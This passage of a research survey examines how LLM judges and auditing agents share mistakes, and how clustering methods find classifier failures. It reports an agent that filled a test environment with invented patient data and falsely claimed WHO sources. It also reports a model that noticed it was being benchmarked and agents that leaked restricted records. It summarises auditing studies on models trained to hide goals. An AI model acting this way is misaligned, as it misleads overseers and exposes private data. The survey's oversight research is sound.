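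Choosing the members carefully helped a little. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two, swapping strong models that duplicated one another for models ranked 15th or lower. This raised the variety measure by 25% to 56% and accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. They searched for the swaps using the same items they scored them on, so some of the accuracy gain may be luck.

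### Difficulty, and why cleverer voting hardly helps

Judges could err together just because some items are hard for everyone. To account for this, Kohli split the items into three groups by how much the human annotators disagreed, and measured how often each judge confused each label with every other label in each group. Kohli then simulated the panel, drawing each judge's vote independently at those rates. The simulated majority was right about 94% of the time, 22 points more than the real panel's majority. Kohli attributes 6.8% of that gap to item difficulty, or 13.5% when the items are split into ten groups instead of three.

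How much difficulty matters depends on how it is defined. If it means the share of models that would get an item wrong, as in Eckhardt and Lee, difficulty would account for all of the overlap in mistakes between randomly chosen models. Kohli's control shows that human disagreement is a poor guide to which items models get wrong, which counts against trying to predict shared blind spots by asking people which cases look tricky.

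Kohli tried two standard alternatives to a majority vote of the judges. The Dawid–Skene method uses only the votes to estimate both each judge's habits and the true labels. It closed 10.5% of the gap on one set, the best result of any stable method, but did worse than the majority vote on the main set. Weighting judges by their accuracy, which requires known answers, raised accuracy on the main set from 72.0% to 72.2%. A third method, which also accounts for correlations between judges, closed 20.6% of the gap on a test of preferences between chatbot replies but did worse than the majority vote on another set.

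Weighting judges only changes how much each of their answers counts. When seven of nine judges make the same mistake, a method without the correct answers has little basis for favoring the other two. Dawid–Skene, like some other methods, assumes that judges' errors are independent, so it counts a shared mistake as evidence for the wrong label.

### The earlier case for varied panels

*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) helped make mixed panels popular. It pooled the verdicts of three small models, from Cohere, Anthropic and OpenAI, on whether answers to factual questions matched a reference answer. The table gives the agreement with human graders as Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

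| | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Average of the three members | 0.736 | 0.885 | 0.840 |
| Best of the three members | 0.749 | 0.902 | 0.873 |
| Panel | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

Kohli describes this as a comparison with the average judge, but Verga and colleagues compared the panel mainly with GPT-4, then the usual choice. They also report each member's score. The panel beats its average member by 0.02 to 0.03 on all three sets. It beats its best member by 0.014 and 0.004 on two sets and loses by 0.006 on the third, much like Kohli's result. Part of GPT-4's deficit came from its prompt, since telling it not to overthink raised its score on Natural Questions from 0.627 to 0.725.

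The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. The best panel member changed from one set to the next, and nobody can identify it without labeled data, so a panel protects against choosing a bad judge. It also dilutes each model's preference for its own answers, which Verga and colleagues observed, and their panel cost a seventh to an eighth as much as GPT-4. Those are good reasons to use a panel, but they have little to do with correcting mistakes that all its members make.

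### Lower correlation, nearly the same false agreement

Gorbett and colleagues tested cross-family pairing most directly. Their test covered 15 open models from five families and five sets of true and false claims. They examined the models' written answers and also used *linear probes*, simple classifiers trained to tell from a model's internal activations whether a claim is true. One kind, the mass-mean probe, uses the difference between the average activations for true and for false claims, and the other uses logistic regression.

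With mass-mean probes, the average error correlation was 0.36 between models in the same family and 0.26 between models from different families. But false agreement, the share of false claims that both models accepted, was only a little lower across families, at 8.9% compared with 9.8% within them. With logistic probes, the correlation was 0.42 within families and 0.35 across them, while false agreement was slightly higher across families, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%.

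The rise occurred because two of the five families had only one model each. Those models appeared only in cross-family pairs and were less accurate than average. When Gorbett and colleagues left them out, false agreement using logistic probes was 8.4% both within and across families. With mass-mean probes, the one-point improvement remained, but it was no longer statistically detectable among pairs of similar size.

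Correlation between the models' errors accounts for only about half of the false agreement here, and the rest would occur even if the errors were independent. Reducing that correlation modestly would therefore lower false agreement by about one percentage point. False agreement ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so an auditor learns far more from testing a specific pair than from knowing who made the models.

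Replacing the models' written answers with mass-mean probes reduced false agreement from 13.3% to 9.1%, after adjusting so that both methods labeled claims true equally often. Nearly all of the improvement came from the probes making fewer errors, and those errors were at least as correlated as the ones in the written answers. However, the probes had the advantage of being trained on labeled claims, while the models answered without any labeled examples.

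### What contradictions can reveal

Measuring false agreement normally requires knowing which claims are false, but Gorbett and colleagues found a way to detect some of it without that knowledge. They pair each claim with its complement, so that exactly one of the two is true, and present both to each model separately. For example, one pair contains the claims that sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two and that sixty-one is larger than seventy-two. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them. If two models each accept both claims, they must share an error.

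Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false statement in ten. In six of the ten, both also accept the true statement. The check finds those six, so false agreement is at least 6%. In the other four, at least one model accepts the false statement and rejects the true one, which Gorbett and colleagues call a *flip*. A model that flips does not contradict itself, so without labels a shared flip looks exactly like two models agreeing on the truth, and more unlabeled data would not help to distinguish them.

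The share of errors the check catches depends on how often the models contradict themselves. It caught 71% to 98% of the shared errors in written answers, but mainly because the models answered "yes" too often and so contradicted themselves frequently. With that bias removed, it caught 30% to 78%. For probes trained on both halves of each pair, it caught 5% to 39% on three of the four sets. A model that has learned to be consistent is also consistent in its remaining mistakes, so the check finds few errors even when false agreement is high.

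In an audit, this check could screen a panel of auditors that votes on failure hypotheses. Someone could ask each auditor whether the classifier does worse on ants on flowers than on other ants, and separately whether it does at least as well, then distrust any auditor that answers yes to both. The check can't help with a failure that no auditor has proposed, because there is no claim to pair with its opposite.

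Gorbett and colleagues also took the claims that both probes accepted and ranked them by how unsure the less confident probe was. In the most doubtful tenth, 23% of claims were false, compared with 10% in a random sample. Using the better probe alone worked better than using both, but telling which probe is better requires labels.

### A judge that works differently

If a model's family has little effect on its mistakes, its type might have more. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared two decision models, TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three of the faster language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. Decision models return probabilities over a fixed list of answers instead of writing text. All five models scored essays, chatbot replies and other texts that people had already scored against the same written criteria.

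Rao and Callison-Burch took each decision model's most confident mistakes, twelve from each of seven sets, and checked the language models' verdicts on the same cases. The language models repeated Jev's wrong answer in 242 of 252 verdicts (96.0%) and the Decider's in 218 of 252 (86.5%). If the errors were independent, the estimated rates would be 50.3% for Jev and 47.9% for the Decider, based on how often each language model gave that wrong answer in other cases with the same criterion and the same human label.

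Disputed labels account for some of this. In the sets with several human raters, the raters disagreed on 62 of Jev's 72 confident mistakes, so the models may sometimes have agreed on a defensible answer. But the models also made the same mistakes where the raters were unanimous.

The overlap in mistakes left little to gain from combining judges. Rao and Callison-Burch simulated a system in which the decision model handled its high-confidence cases and passed the rest to one of the fast language models. Even with the confidence cutoff chosen in hindsight, this system beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points. Pooling all the judges' verdicts never did reliably better than the most accurate judge. The decision models were far cheaper, so the combination could still save money.

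The one clear exception was a set of essays by English learners. The Decider matched the human label there in 47% to 51% of cases, depending on how Rao and Callison-Burch posed the question, while the language models matched it in 14% to 30%. The language models were also wrong on all twelve of the Decider's most confident mistakes, but they often gave an even lower score than the Decider did. Rao and Callison-Burch have no explanation for the Decider's good result.

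This is a weaker test of a different method than it appears, because the Decider is a fine-tuned Qwen language model. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is from the same family as one of the three language-model judges, also labeled some of the Decider's training data. TypeSafe doesn't disclose Jev's training data. Changing the form of the output seems to leave most of the shared knowledge intact, much as changing the programming language did in the repeat of Knight and Leveson's experiment. None of these studies measures how often caption-free clustering and language models miss the same failures.

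### Answering a question and thinking of one

All these studies tested models on fixed items. This fairly closely matches the audit step in which several models vote on whether a proposed failure hypothesis is true or whether a photograph fits the description. The results give a strong reason not to treat agreement at that step as confirmation. Even when Kohli's nine judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

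Searching for failures is a different task, and even on the same data, the error rate is lower if only one judge has to be right. Kohli's majority vote was wrong on 28.0% of the items, but all nine judges were wrong on only 5.1%. On 22.9% of the items, at least one judge was right but the majority vote was wrong.

The 5.1% figure doesn't apply to audits, though. With three possible labels, at least one judge is likely to be right by chance. Nine judges guessing at random would all be wrong on only 2.6% of the items, compared with 5.1% for the nine real models. A search for unknown failures has no short list of options, so random guesses would find almost none of them.

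It isn't clear whether two auditors overlap more or less when they have to come up with the failures themselves. They might overlap less because there are so many possible ideas that each model could explore different ones. They might overlap more because some failures are hard to describe, and on those two language-first auditors could have a correlation far above 0.39. These studies couldn't include such failures, since every item was already in words and had an answer that somebody could supply.

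## What auditors from different families find in open-ended audits

When an auditor decides what to look for, a second auditor can help by looking elsewhere. Most evidence on how often this happens comes from audits of software, test environments and records of agents' work. Repeating an audit with the same model turned up many new problems, and switching to another developer's model turned up some more. Neither helped much with a kind of fault that models looked for only when the prompt named it.

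### Two models audit the same library

Momeu and Sen (2026), in *Agentic Discovery of Soundness Bugs in Safe Rust Bindings*, had Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and the open model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash audit git2. This library lets programs written in the language Rust use an older C library for the version-control system Git. Rust normally prevents a program from reading memory that it has already released. But its compiler can't check C code, so developers of a library like git2 must express the C code's rules in Rust, and they sometimes get one wrong. In a similar library, ssh2, one function returns text whose memory the next call to that function releases, and nothing stops a program from reading the text afterwards.

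The auditors read the code, chose what to investigate and could write small programs to demonstrate faults. The full-guidance prompt listed kinds of fault, rules for evidence and a target of 25 findings. The auditors could also read the project's public list of known issues, so Momeu and Sen counted a defect as a discovery only if nobody had reported it publicly. This restriction mattered because in 15 of DeepSeek's 18 audits, the reasoning included a statement that the model was taking part in a benchmark, and several of those audits began by reproducing the listed issues.

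Claude and DeepSeek each ran three audits with full guidance. Claude's audits found 12, 18 and 16 unreported defects, or 26 after removing duplicates. DeepSeek's found 14, 20 and 18, or 25 after removing duplicates. Both models found 18 of the same defects, so together they found 33 different ones.

| Audits with full guidance | Different unreported defects | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One by Claude (average) | 15.3 | $10.20 |
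| Two by Claude (average) | 22.0 | $20.40 |
| Three by Claude | 26 | $30.60 |
| One by DeepSeek (average) | 17.3 | $2.87 |
| Two by DeepSeek (average) | 22.3 | $5.74 |
| Three by DeepSeek | 25 | $8.61 |
| Three by each | 33 | $39.21 |

DeepSeek's audits added seven defects to Claude's list, and Claude's added eight to DeepSeek's. But adding a second model also meant adding three runs, and three more runs of the first model would have found some new defects too. Momeu and Sen did not run six audits using one auditor model and the same guidance, which would have separated the effect of changing models from the effect of adding runs.

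A rough estimate from the table suggests that switching models for three more audits finds two to five more defects than repeating the same model. Claude's second audit added 6.7 defects on average and its third added 4.0, or 60% as many. If the gains kept shrinking at that rate, three more Claude audits would add about 4.7 defects, compared with the seven that DeepSeek added. Three more DeepSeek audits would add about 2.6, compared with Claude's eight. The real advantage of switching is probably smaller, because gains from repeated audits tend to shrink more slowly later on when some defects are much harder to find than others.

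Adding a second model also raises the cost per new defect. Momeu and Sen put the average cost of an unreported defect at $0.67 for Claude and $0.17 for DeepSeek, counting each audit separately. The seven defects that only DeepSeek found cost $1.23 each, and the eight that only Claude found cost $3.83 each. Ten more DeepSeek audits would have cost the same as the three Claude audits, but by the same rough estimate those ten would have found only about three more defects.

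### Changing the prompt instead

DeepSeek's results changed more with the prompt than with the addition of Claude. With no guidance, its three audits found 18, 0 and 14 unreported defects. The audit that found none only restated public issues. When Momeu and Sen added only the prompt section that sets a target number of findings, the audits found 30, 30 and 22. Together, these audits found 38 different defects, five more than both models combined found with full guidance. They cost about $9, less than a quarter as much.

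But the evidence was weaker. Only 35% of the findings in those three audits met the rules for evidence and reporting, compared with 74% of DeepSeek's findings when it had full guidance. A target also had no effect on Claude, which was asked for at least 60 findings but filed 26 and stopped after 16 minutes.

Demanding more findings might have led the models to invent some. To test this, Momeu and Sen set the same target of 25 for a library in which their earlier audits had found few faults. Each model audited the library three times. Every audit produced one or two findings, none of them false, and all six found the same serious fault. In the main study, a judge model rated one of 838 findings false. The judge only read the findings and came from the same developer as Claude. However, other agents reran a sample of 33 stored programs, and 31 reproduced the reported result.

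Pooling findings is unusually safe in this setting because a reproducible crash is usually enough to show that a fault is real. Testing a failure hypothesis about a classifier usually requires fresh, labeled data, so pooled findings that hadn't been verified would take much more work to check.

### A blind spot that both models shared

Rust programmers can mark a function as unsafe, which means calling it is safe only if the caller meets certain conditions. The function's documentation has to state these conditions, and this statement is its *contract*. If the contract omits a condition, a programmer can follow the contract exactly and still corrupt the program's memory.

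No unprompted audit by either model found an unreported contract defect. DeepSeek's audits at most repeated a public complaint about missing safety comments. When the prompt named contracts as something to check, both models found a contract that failed to say that the function takes ownership of the memory passed to it. Adding the other model to an unprompted audit would not have revealed this defect.

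The evidence on contracts is thin, though. The audits filed 17 findings about them in total. The judge rated 14 of these trivial, while a second model rated 14 of the same 17 substantial. Only six included a program that demonstrated the problem, and four of those showed the same omission. Momeu and Sen's earlier audits of git2 had found only four contract defects, so there was little to find, and some of the unprompted audits may have missed them by chance.

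Unnecessary unsafe code is a better example because git2 has plenty of it. Again, no unprompted audit by either model reported any. Momeu and Sen then ran one Claude audit with a request that named only this category. The audit took 56 minutes, cost $13.48 and filed 28 findings, each with a patch that removed unsafe code and still passed the library's tests. The judge rated nine of them trivial and none false.

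Claude was clearly able to find these problems, so the gap came from how it interpreted the task. Its interpretation was reasonable because unnecessary unsafe code works correctly, and many programmers wouldn't call it a defect. But models from two developers interpreted the task the same way, so an engineer who wanted the wider search would have learned nothing from comparing their reports.

Naming a category can also narrow the search. When Momeu and Sen gave DeepSeek three categories and told it to ignore all others, its audits found only 7, 1 and 5 unreported defects. Named categories therefore work better when they add to an open search than when they replace it. They also can't help with faults that nobody can put into words.

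### The same omission in ten models

Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, found a similar omission among agents doing ordinary work. They simulated company workflows in which several agents shared a task. In one workflow, an assistant forwarded an employee's question to a specialist with access to restricted records. The specialist could ask what the employee was allowed to see, but none did in 90 runs with ten models from seven developers. Restricted information reached an unauthorized employee in 70 of those runs.

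The researchers then changed the workflow so that every forwarded question had to list the employee's permissions. In 20 new runs, all with one model, no restricted information reached the wrong person. The result shows that models from seven developers can all leave out the same check until the workflow requires it, although these agents weren't auditing anything.

Ma and colleagues also compared auditors directly by giving each one the same task: 100 records of simulated workflows, 44 of which contained a planted failure. In one such failure, four agents each paid a customer an amount within their own limits, but the total of $54.99 exceeded the company cap of $40. The auditor had to report in a fixed format where the failure arose, how it spread and which recorded steps prove it. A citation counted as checkable if it pointed to a step that exists in the record.

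| Auditor | Report format | Planted failures found, out of 44 | Findings with checkable citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Fixed | 44 | 98.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Fixed | 44 | 97.6% |
| Kimi K2.6 | Fixed | 41 | 95.9% |
| Grok 4.20 Reasoning | Fixed | 18 | 75.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Free text | 43 | 48.3% |

Ma and colleagues conclude that the findings are checkable because of their format rather than the model. Replacing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with DeepSeek or Kimi lowered the share by at most three percentage points, while removing the format lowered it by about fifty. Grok doesn't fit this conclusion, because its share was 24 points lower and it missed more than half of the planted failures.

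The format also had almost no effect on what GPT-5.6 Sol found, since the free-text version caught 43 of the 44 failures. The format mainly made the findings easier for someone else to check. A checkable citation can point to a step that doesn't support the claim, so these percentages don't measure whether the findings were true.

Because GPT-5.6 Sol found every planted failure, another auditor could add only problems the researchers had not planted. GPT-5.6 Sol reported a problem in 33 of the other 56 records. Some reports like these are probably correct. Ma and colleagues reviewed 30 similar reports from a later test and classified 14 as related risks, 14 as operational failures and two as unproven leads.

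The published totals and each auditor's rate of agreement with GPT-5.6 Sol on whether a record contained a problem imply that DeepSeek and Grok each flagged only one record that GPT-5.6 Sol had passed, and Kimi flagged none. Two auditors can flag the same record for different reasons, so the others may have contributed more than this count suggests. Each auditor also ran only once, and a second run of GPT-5.6 Sol might have flagged a few new records too.

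### Checking one's own work

A model from another family may be more useful when the first model would otherwise audit its own work. *Gym-Anything* (Aggarwal, Neubig and Welleck, 2026) used AI agents to install and configure software so that other agents could practice using it. One agent built each setup, and another audited it against a checklist. For ten programs, the paper compared an audit by the model that built the setup with an audit by a different model.

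Self-audits and audits by a different model both caught all the critical problems. The different model found an average of 2.1 additional problems per setup, mostly of low or moderate severity. In one case, the builder had filled a medical laboratory system with invented patients and written in code comments that the data followed World Health Organization sources. The self-audit rated the patient data as good, but the other model opened the script and found the list of made-up patients.

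Both auditors had the same checklist, which asked whether the data was real and told them to ignore comments in the code. Naming the category was not enough here, because the auditor also had to doubt the builder's account. Aggarwal and colleagues attribute the difference to a model's tendency not to challenge its own earlier output. This fits Goel and colleagues' finding that judges favor models whose mistakes resemble their own.

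The 2.1 additional problems don't isolate the effect of changing the model, because a second self-audit would probably have found something new too, as repeated audits did for Momeu and Sen. A critical problem that both auditors missed would also go uncounted, because the researchers had no separate list of the problems in each setup.

### Repeated audits of a trained model

In 2025, Anthropic tested auditing agents on language models it had deliberately given bad behaviors. In one test, an agent had to discover a goal that the model had been trained to keep secret. The agent could talk to the model, search its training data and examine its internal workings. A single agent succeeded 13% of the time and often stuck with an early hypothesis. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and had another process combine their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

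Repetition produced a large gain, but a smaller one than it could have. If each run has an independent 13% chance of success, at least one of four runs will succeed 43% of the time. Anthropic used many runs, so their conclusions probably included the right answer more often than the combined result was correct. The remaining difficulty would then be picking the right answer out of the wrong ones, which is the problem of combining findings discussed earlier.

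Running an agent again seems to help less when the behavior itself is hard to detect. A second agent built tests for behaviors that the researchers had named, and in 88% of its attempts the test distinguished a model with the behavior from one without it. Most failures involved a few subtle or rare behaviors, so another attempt at those would often have failed again. A third agent held hundreds of conversations with each model and discovered seven of ten implanted behaviors, but a person then had to review many transcripts that only looked suspicious.

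Anthropic found that tools for examining the model's internals and searching its training data were key to discovering the hidden goal. These tools give the auditor evidence it can't get from conversation, so adding them comes closer to using a different method than adding another language model with the same access would. However, Anthropic developed the agent on the same test it used to measure success, and implanted behaviors may not resemble those that arise naturally.

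These results show what repeating an audit of a trained model adds, but not what an auditor from another developer would add. A researcher could separate the two effects by comparing six audits by one model with three audits by each of two models, using the same target and prompt, but none of these studies does that.

### Similar investigations, shared mistakes

Auditors from different families may overlap partly because they investigate problems in similar ways. In *Taxi*, Dar (2026) analyzed four agents, two built on different Google models, one on an Anthropic model and one on a DeepSeek model. Each agent classified 2,737 warnings from software that scans code for security flaws as real or false alarms. The agents were given the warnings but chose which files to read and what to search for, in up to 20 steps.

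All four agents were wrong on 574 warnings, compared with about 120 expected if their errors were independent. Nearly half of those warnings came from one project whose labels look doubtful, because the code that the agents called vulnerable appears exploitable. Without that project, all four were wrong on 309 warnings, compared with about 65 expected.

Dar also compared the mix of steps the agents took, such as tracing data or looking for protections. The similarity was 0.58 between two models on the same warning and 0.29 for the same model on two different warnings. Models that reached opposite verdicts investigated almost as similarly as models that agreed. For one warning, Claude and DeepSeek read the same three files in the same order, but one called it a vulnerability and the other a false alarm.

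Part of this similarity comes from the setup, because every agent started from the same warning and had the same tools. Findings can differ more when auditors are free to start anywhere in a large library. In Momeu and Sen's study, even DeepSeek's three unguided audits had no unreported defect in common.

All four agents did badly on some topics. Each was right only about a quarter of the time on warnings about network encryption, and about as rarely on warnings about malicious scripts in web pages. Dar found these weak spots by clustering the agents' steps and comparing the verdicts in each cluster with the correct labels, rather than by asking another model to guess where the agents might fail. He first sorted the steps by the tool used, then clustered them by their embeddings, and only afterwards had an agent name the clusters.

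## Clustering errors before naming them, tested on planted failures

Several methods for auditing image classifiers cluster errors before naming them, as Dar did with his agents' steps. Researchers mostly test these methods on planted failures, so that they know what the methods should find. The better methods recover a good share of these failures within minutes and without writing a caption. But nearly every planted failure comes from an attribute that already had a name, so the tests are weak evidence that the methods can find failures that are hard to describe.

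### The procedure, with twelve photographs

An audit of this kind uses labeled examples that the audited model did not train on. Yu and colleagues explain that a deep network usually fits its training data so closely that its few mistakes there reveal little about how it will do on other data. Software computes an embedding of each example and often compresses it to fewer dimensions. It then groups the examples by both their position in the embedding space and the model's errors, and ranks the groups before anyone looks at them.

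Suppose a classifier has labeled twelve photographs of ants, and a two-dimensional embedding puts them at the positions below. The software has the positions and the errors but not the words in the left column.

| Setting | Correct | Misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Leaf | (1,1), (1,2), (2,1) | (2,2) |
| Flower | (7,2) | (6,1), (6,2), (7,1) |
| Soil | (4,6), (4,7) | (5,6), (5,7) |

Grouping by position alone produces the three rows of the table, with error rates of 25%, 75% and 50%. To take the errors into account, the software can add a third coordinate that equals 0 for a correctly classified photograph and $w$ for a misclassified one. It can then run k-means, an algorithm that keeps the members of each group close to their average.

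With $w = 2$ and four groups, k-means leaves the leaf and flower groups whole and splits the soil group into two pairs, one classified correctly and one misclassified. Someone looking at the misclassified pair might notice that the photographer used a flash both times.

With $w = 10$, errors get too much weight. The misclassified ant on a leaf is 10 units from the correctly classified ant beside it and 4 from the nearest misclassified ant on a flower, so K-means groups it with the three flower mistakes. The group has an error rate of 100%, but the ant on a leaf makes it harder to see what the members share.

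The ranking also matters. With $w = 2$, sorting by error rate would put the soil pair first, because its error rate is 100%. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) instead multiplies the error rate by the number of errors. The flower group then scores $0.75 \times 3 = 2.25$ and the soil pair $1 \times 2 = 2$, so the larger group comes first.

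The soil pair's 100% is partly an artifact because k-means used the errors to form the group. So someone still has to test any description of the group on new photographs.

### Domino and PlaneSpot

Domino, which a team at Stanford developed, treats each group as a set of probability distributions. Group $j$ has a share of the data, a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution of embeddings $z$ around a center, a distribution of true labels $y$ and a distribution of predictions $\hat y$. Domino chooses all of these to maximize

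$$\sum_i \log \sum_j P(S_j)\,P(z_i \mid S_j)\,P(y_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}\,P(\hat y_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}.$$

The weight $\gamma$ plays the role of $w$ in the ant example. At $\gamma = 0$, only position would count. *Domino* used $\gamma = 10$, so if a photograph's prediction is twice as probable under one group as under another, that alone favors the first group by a factor of $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. Such a large weight makes sense because the embedding can have 128 dimensions, and each of them contributes a factor too. *Domino* also tried attaching the loss (a number for how wrong the model is) to the embedding and clustering the result, but this often missed the failures, probably because the other dimensions outweighed the loss.

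Because Domino models labels and predictions separately, it also tends to keep different types of error apart, such as missed cars and false alarms. Spotlight, an earlier method that inspired Domino, searches the embedding for a region where the average loss is high, so it can mix the two types when they have the same loss.

Domino fits 25 groups and returns those whose labels and predictions differ most. If 90% of a group's photographs show a car but the model predicts "car" for 20%, the difference is $|0.9 - 0.2| + |0.1 - 0.8| = 1.4$. Domino then names each group by comparing its average embedding with the embeddings of thousands of phrases. On photographs with planted failures, the correct name ranked first in 35% to 41% of cases and in the top ten in 49% to 57%, depending on the type of failure.

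Plumb and colleagues' method, PlaneSpot, works on one class at a time. It takes the audited model's representation of each image from the last layer before the output. A neural network called scvis turns these representations into a two-dimensional map on which similar images lie close together. PlaneSpot scales both coordinates to run from 0 to 1 and adds a third, the model's confidence in the correct class multiplied by a weight. It then fits Gaussian clusters to the points, using a statistical criterion to choose the number of clusters.

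The weight on confidence was only 0.025, so the difference between full confidence and none counts for a fortieth of the map's width. In a tuning test on 20 models, adding confidence raised the average share of planted failures found from 57% to 95%. In a separate test on 50 models, PlaneSpot found 85% of planted failures with a two-dimensional map and 53% with a 16-dimensional one. People can also view the two-dimensional map directly.

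### InfEmbed

InfEmbed groups test examples by the training examples that influenced them, because its developers look for the shared cause of a group's mistakes in the training data. The *influence* of a training example $z'$ on a test example $z$ estimates how much the loss on $z$ would change if someone removed $z'$ and retrained the model:

$$I(z', z) = \nabla L(z')^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla L(z).$$

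$\nabla L$ is the gradient of the loss, which gives the direction in which each example pushes the model's parameters. $H$, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. For a large model it is too big to write down, so InfEmbed approximates it. This gives every example an *influence embedding* $\mu(z)$ of about 100 numbers, and the dot product $\mu(z') \cdot \mu(z)$ equals the approximate influence. Test examples with similar embeddings are influenced similarly by the whole training set, and k-means groups them.

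InfEmbed needs no weight to balance position against error. If it uses only the model's last layer, and leaves out the Hessian, the similarity of two examples is

$$(y - p)\cdot(y' - p') \;\times\; x \cdot x',$$

where $y$ is the true label, $p$ the predicted probabilities and $x$ the model's representation of the image. Take a dog that the model calls a cat with 90% confidence. With "dog" listed first, $y - p$ is $(0.9, -0.9)$. The first factor is then 1.62 when the other image is a dog with the same mistake, 0.18 when it is a dog that the model recognizes with 90% confidence, and -1.62 when it is a cat that the model mistakes for a dog. Images that look alike to the model but go wrong in opposite ways end up far apart.

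*Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* applied InfEmbed to a standard ImageNet classifier, searching for groups of at least 25 photographs on which the classifier was right at most 40% of the time. InfEmbed returned 25 groups, one of which consisted mainly of vine snakes and analog clocks. To find out why, InfEmbed's developers looked up the photographs whose influence most harmed the group. The four most harmful all showed a clock hand, which resembles a thin snake.

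An auditor that lists likely failures in words would probably not have put snakes and clocks together. The failure is easy to describe after seeing the pictures but hard to think of beforehand. The explanation is less certain because it comes from looking at a few photographs. InfEmbed's developers acknowledge that users must work out for themselves which feature of the harmful examples caused the errors.

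### MCSD

MCSD, which Yu and colleagues developed, doesn't divide all the data into groups. It searches for one group of limited size that has high loss and whose members lie close together. It first connects each example to its ten nearest neighbors in the embedding, setting $q_{ij} = 1$ if $j$ is one of $i$'s neighbors and 0 otherwise. It then gives every example a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1 to maximize

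$$\sum_i w_i \ell_i + \lambda \sum_i \sum_j w_i w_j q_{ij}, \qquad \text{subject to } \sum_i w_i \le \alpha n.$$

The first sum rewards high loss $\ell_i$, and the second rewards choosing examples that are neighbors of each other. The group may contain at most a share $\alpha$ of the $n$ examples. This is a quadratic program, an optimization problem with products of two variables, and MCSD solves it with a commercial solver.

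The twelve ant photographs show how the two sums trade off. Suppose each photograph has three neighbors, the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, and the group is limited to four photographs. The flower group contains three mistakes and twelve neighbor links, so it scores $3 + 12\lambda$. Any four mistakes have a total loss of 4 and at most six links, so they score at most $4 + 6\lambda$. The flower group scores higher if $\lambda$ is above 1/6. Below that, MCSD would pick four mistakes from different settings.

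To find more failures, the user removes the first group and runs MCSD again. Because MCSD needs only the loss, it also works for tasks other than classification. Yu and colleagues applied it to a model that locates objects in driving scenes. For both pedestrians and traffic lights, it picked out images taken at night, on which the model did worse than average. Images chosen only for their high loss, without the neighbor term, had no obvious pattern.

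The limit on group size affects what MCSD finds. On photographs of people with blond hair, a classifier was right 76.4% of the time. Its accuracy on the group MCSD returned was 19.2% when Yu and colleagues limited the group to 1% of the photographs, and 67.7% when the limit was 30%. They set the limit from experience and leave a better rule to future work.

### What the embedding leaves out

None of these algorithms can recover a group if the embedding scatters its members among other examples. The choice of embedding therefore determines which failures a method can find. This problem also arises with medical images.

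Domino usually relies on CLIP, which learned from 400 million image-text pairs. Clustering in CLIP's embedding involves no captioning, but CLIP learned from captions which images to treat as similar, so the clustering can miss some of the same errors as language-first auditing, such as those involving spatial relations. *Domino* asks which errors a biased embedding might cause the method to miss.

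PlaneSpot avoids this by using the audited model's own representation, and InfEmbed by using the model's gradients. Neither depends on text, unless the audited model itself learned from captions, as the CLIP classifier in the ant-and-flower example did. The InfEmbed paper adds that a method tied to CLIP is hard to use on data unlike CLIP's training images, such as audio. For chest X-rays, *Domino* had to train new embeddings on radiologists' reports. It assumed that the reports described the images well enough and mentioned anything that might mislead the model, so the audit again depends on what people write down.

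The model's own representation has a different weakness, since the model may have discarded the information that would set its failures apart. *Domino* held the clustering algorithm fixed and changed only the embedding. On photographs, the audited model's own representation scored nearly 15 percentage points lower than CLIP. The gap was much smaller when the model had learned to rely on a misleading clue, such as eyeglasses, which it has to represent in order to use.

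But captions don't seem to explain CLIP's advantage in that test. BiT, an image network trained without captions, did as well as CLIP. CLIP beat BiT, by 9 points, only when the team replaced the trained models with simulated predictions. Even that result may overstate CLIP's advantage, because every failure in the test had a name, and an embedding trained with captions should be good at finding things that have names.

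The order reversed on simple drawn shapes, where Domino found 64% of planted failures with CLIP and 80% with the audited model's own representation, according to Plumb and colleagues. They suggest that CLIP works better on photographs because photographs resemble its training data. An auditor who doesn't know what kind of failure to expect has a good reason to run the same algorithm on more than one embedding.

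### How researchers plant failures

The most common test is dcbench, a benchmark that grew out of the work on Domino. It contains classifiers that researchers trained on altered data so that they would fail on a known slice. The alterations are of three types:

- For a *rare slice*, the researchers remove most examples of one subclass from the training data, leaving it at 1% to 10% of its class.
- For a *correlation slice*, they select training data in which the label goes together with an unrelated attribute, so that the model learns to rely on the attribute.
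- For a *noisy-label slice*, they give wrong labels to 1% to 30% of the training examples in one subclass.

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues work through an example of a correlation slice in *An Introduction to Slice Discovery with Domino*. They selected 30,000 portraits from CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits labeled for 40 attributes, so that neckties and eyeglasses had a correlation of 0.8. They then trained a model to detect neckties. The model correctly rejected 99.1% of all people without a necktie, but only about half of those who wore eyeglasses. The planted failure was therefore on people with eyeglasses and no necktie. Domino had no access to the eyeglasses labels, but it returned a group whose ten highest-ranked portraits all showed such people.

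The original test had 1,235 settings, each with its own model: 984 used photographs, 221 used chest X-rays and 30 used recordings of brain activity. Domino did best, identifying the planted slice in 36% of settings, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods, but Eyuboglu and colleagues stress that it still missed more than 60%. Some of the groups Domino returned had no visible theme.

More than half of the settings, 706 of the 1,235, involve correlation slices. On correlation slices in photographs, *Domino* reports that its clustering did worse than a baseline that only sorts examples by their true label and the model's prediction. In the necktie example, most people whom the model wrongly labels as wearing a necktie probably wear eyeglasses, so someone could spot the pattern by looking through the false positives. Clustering was far more useful on rare and noisy-label slices, where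 Domino scored about twice as high as the next-best method.

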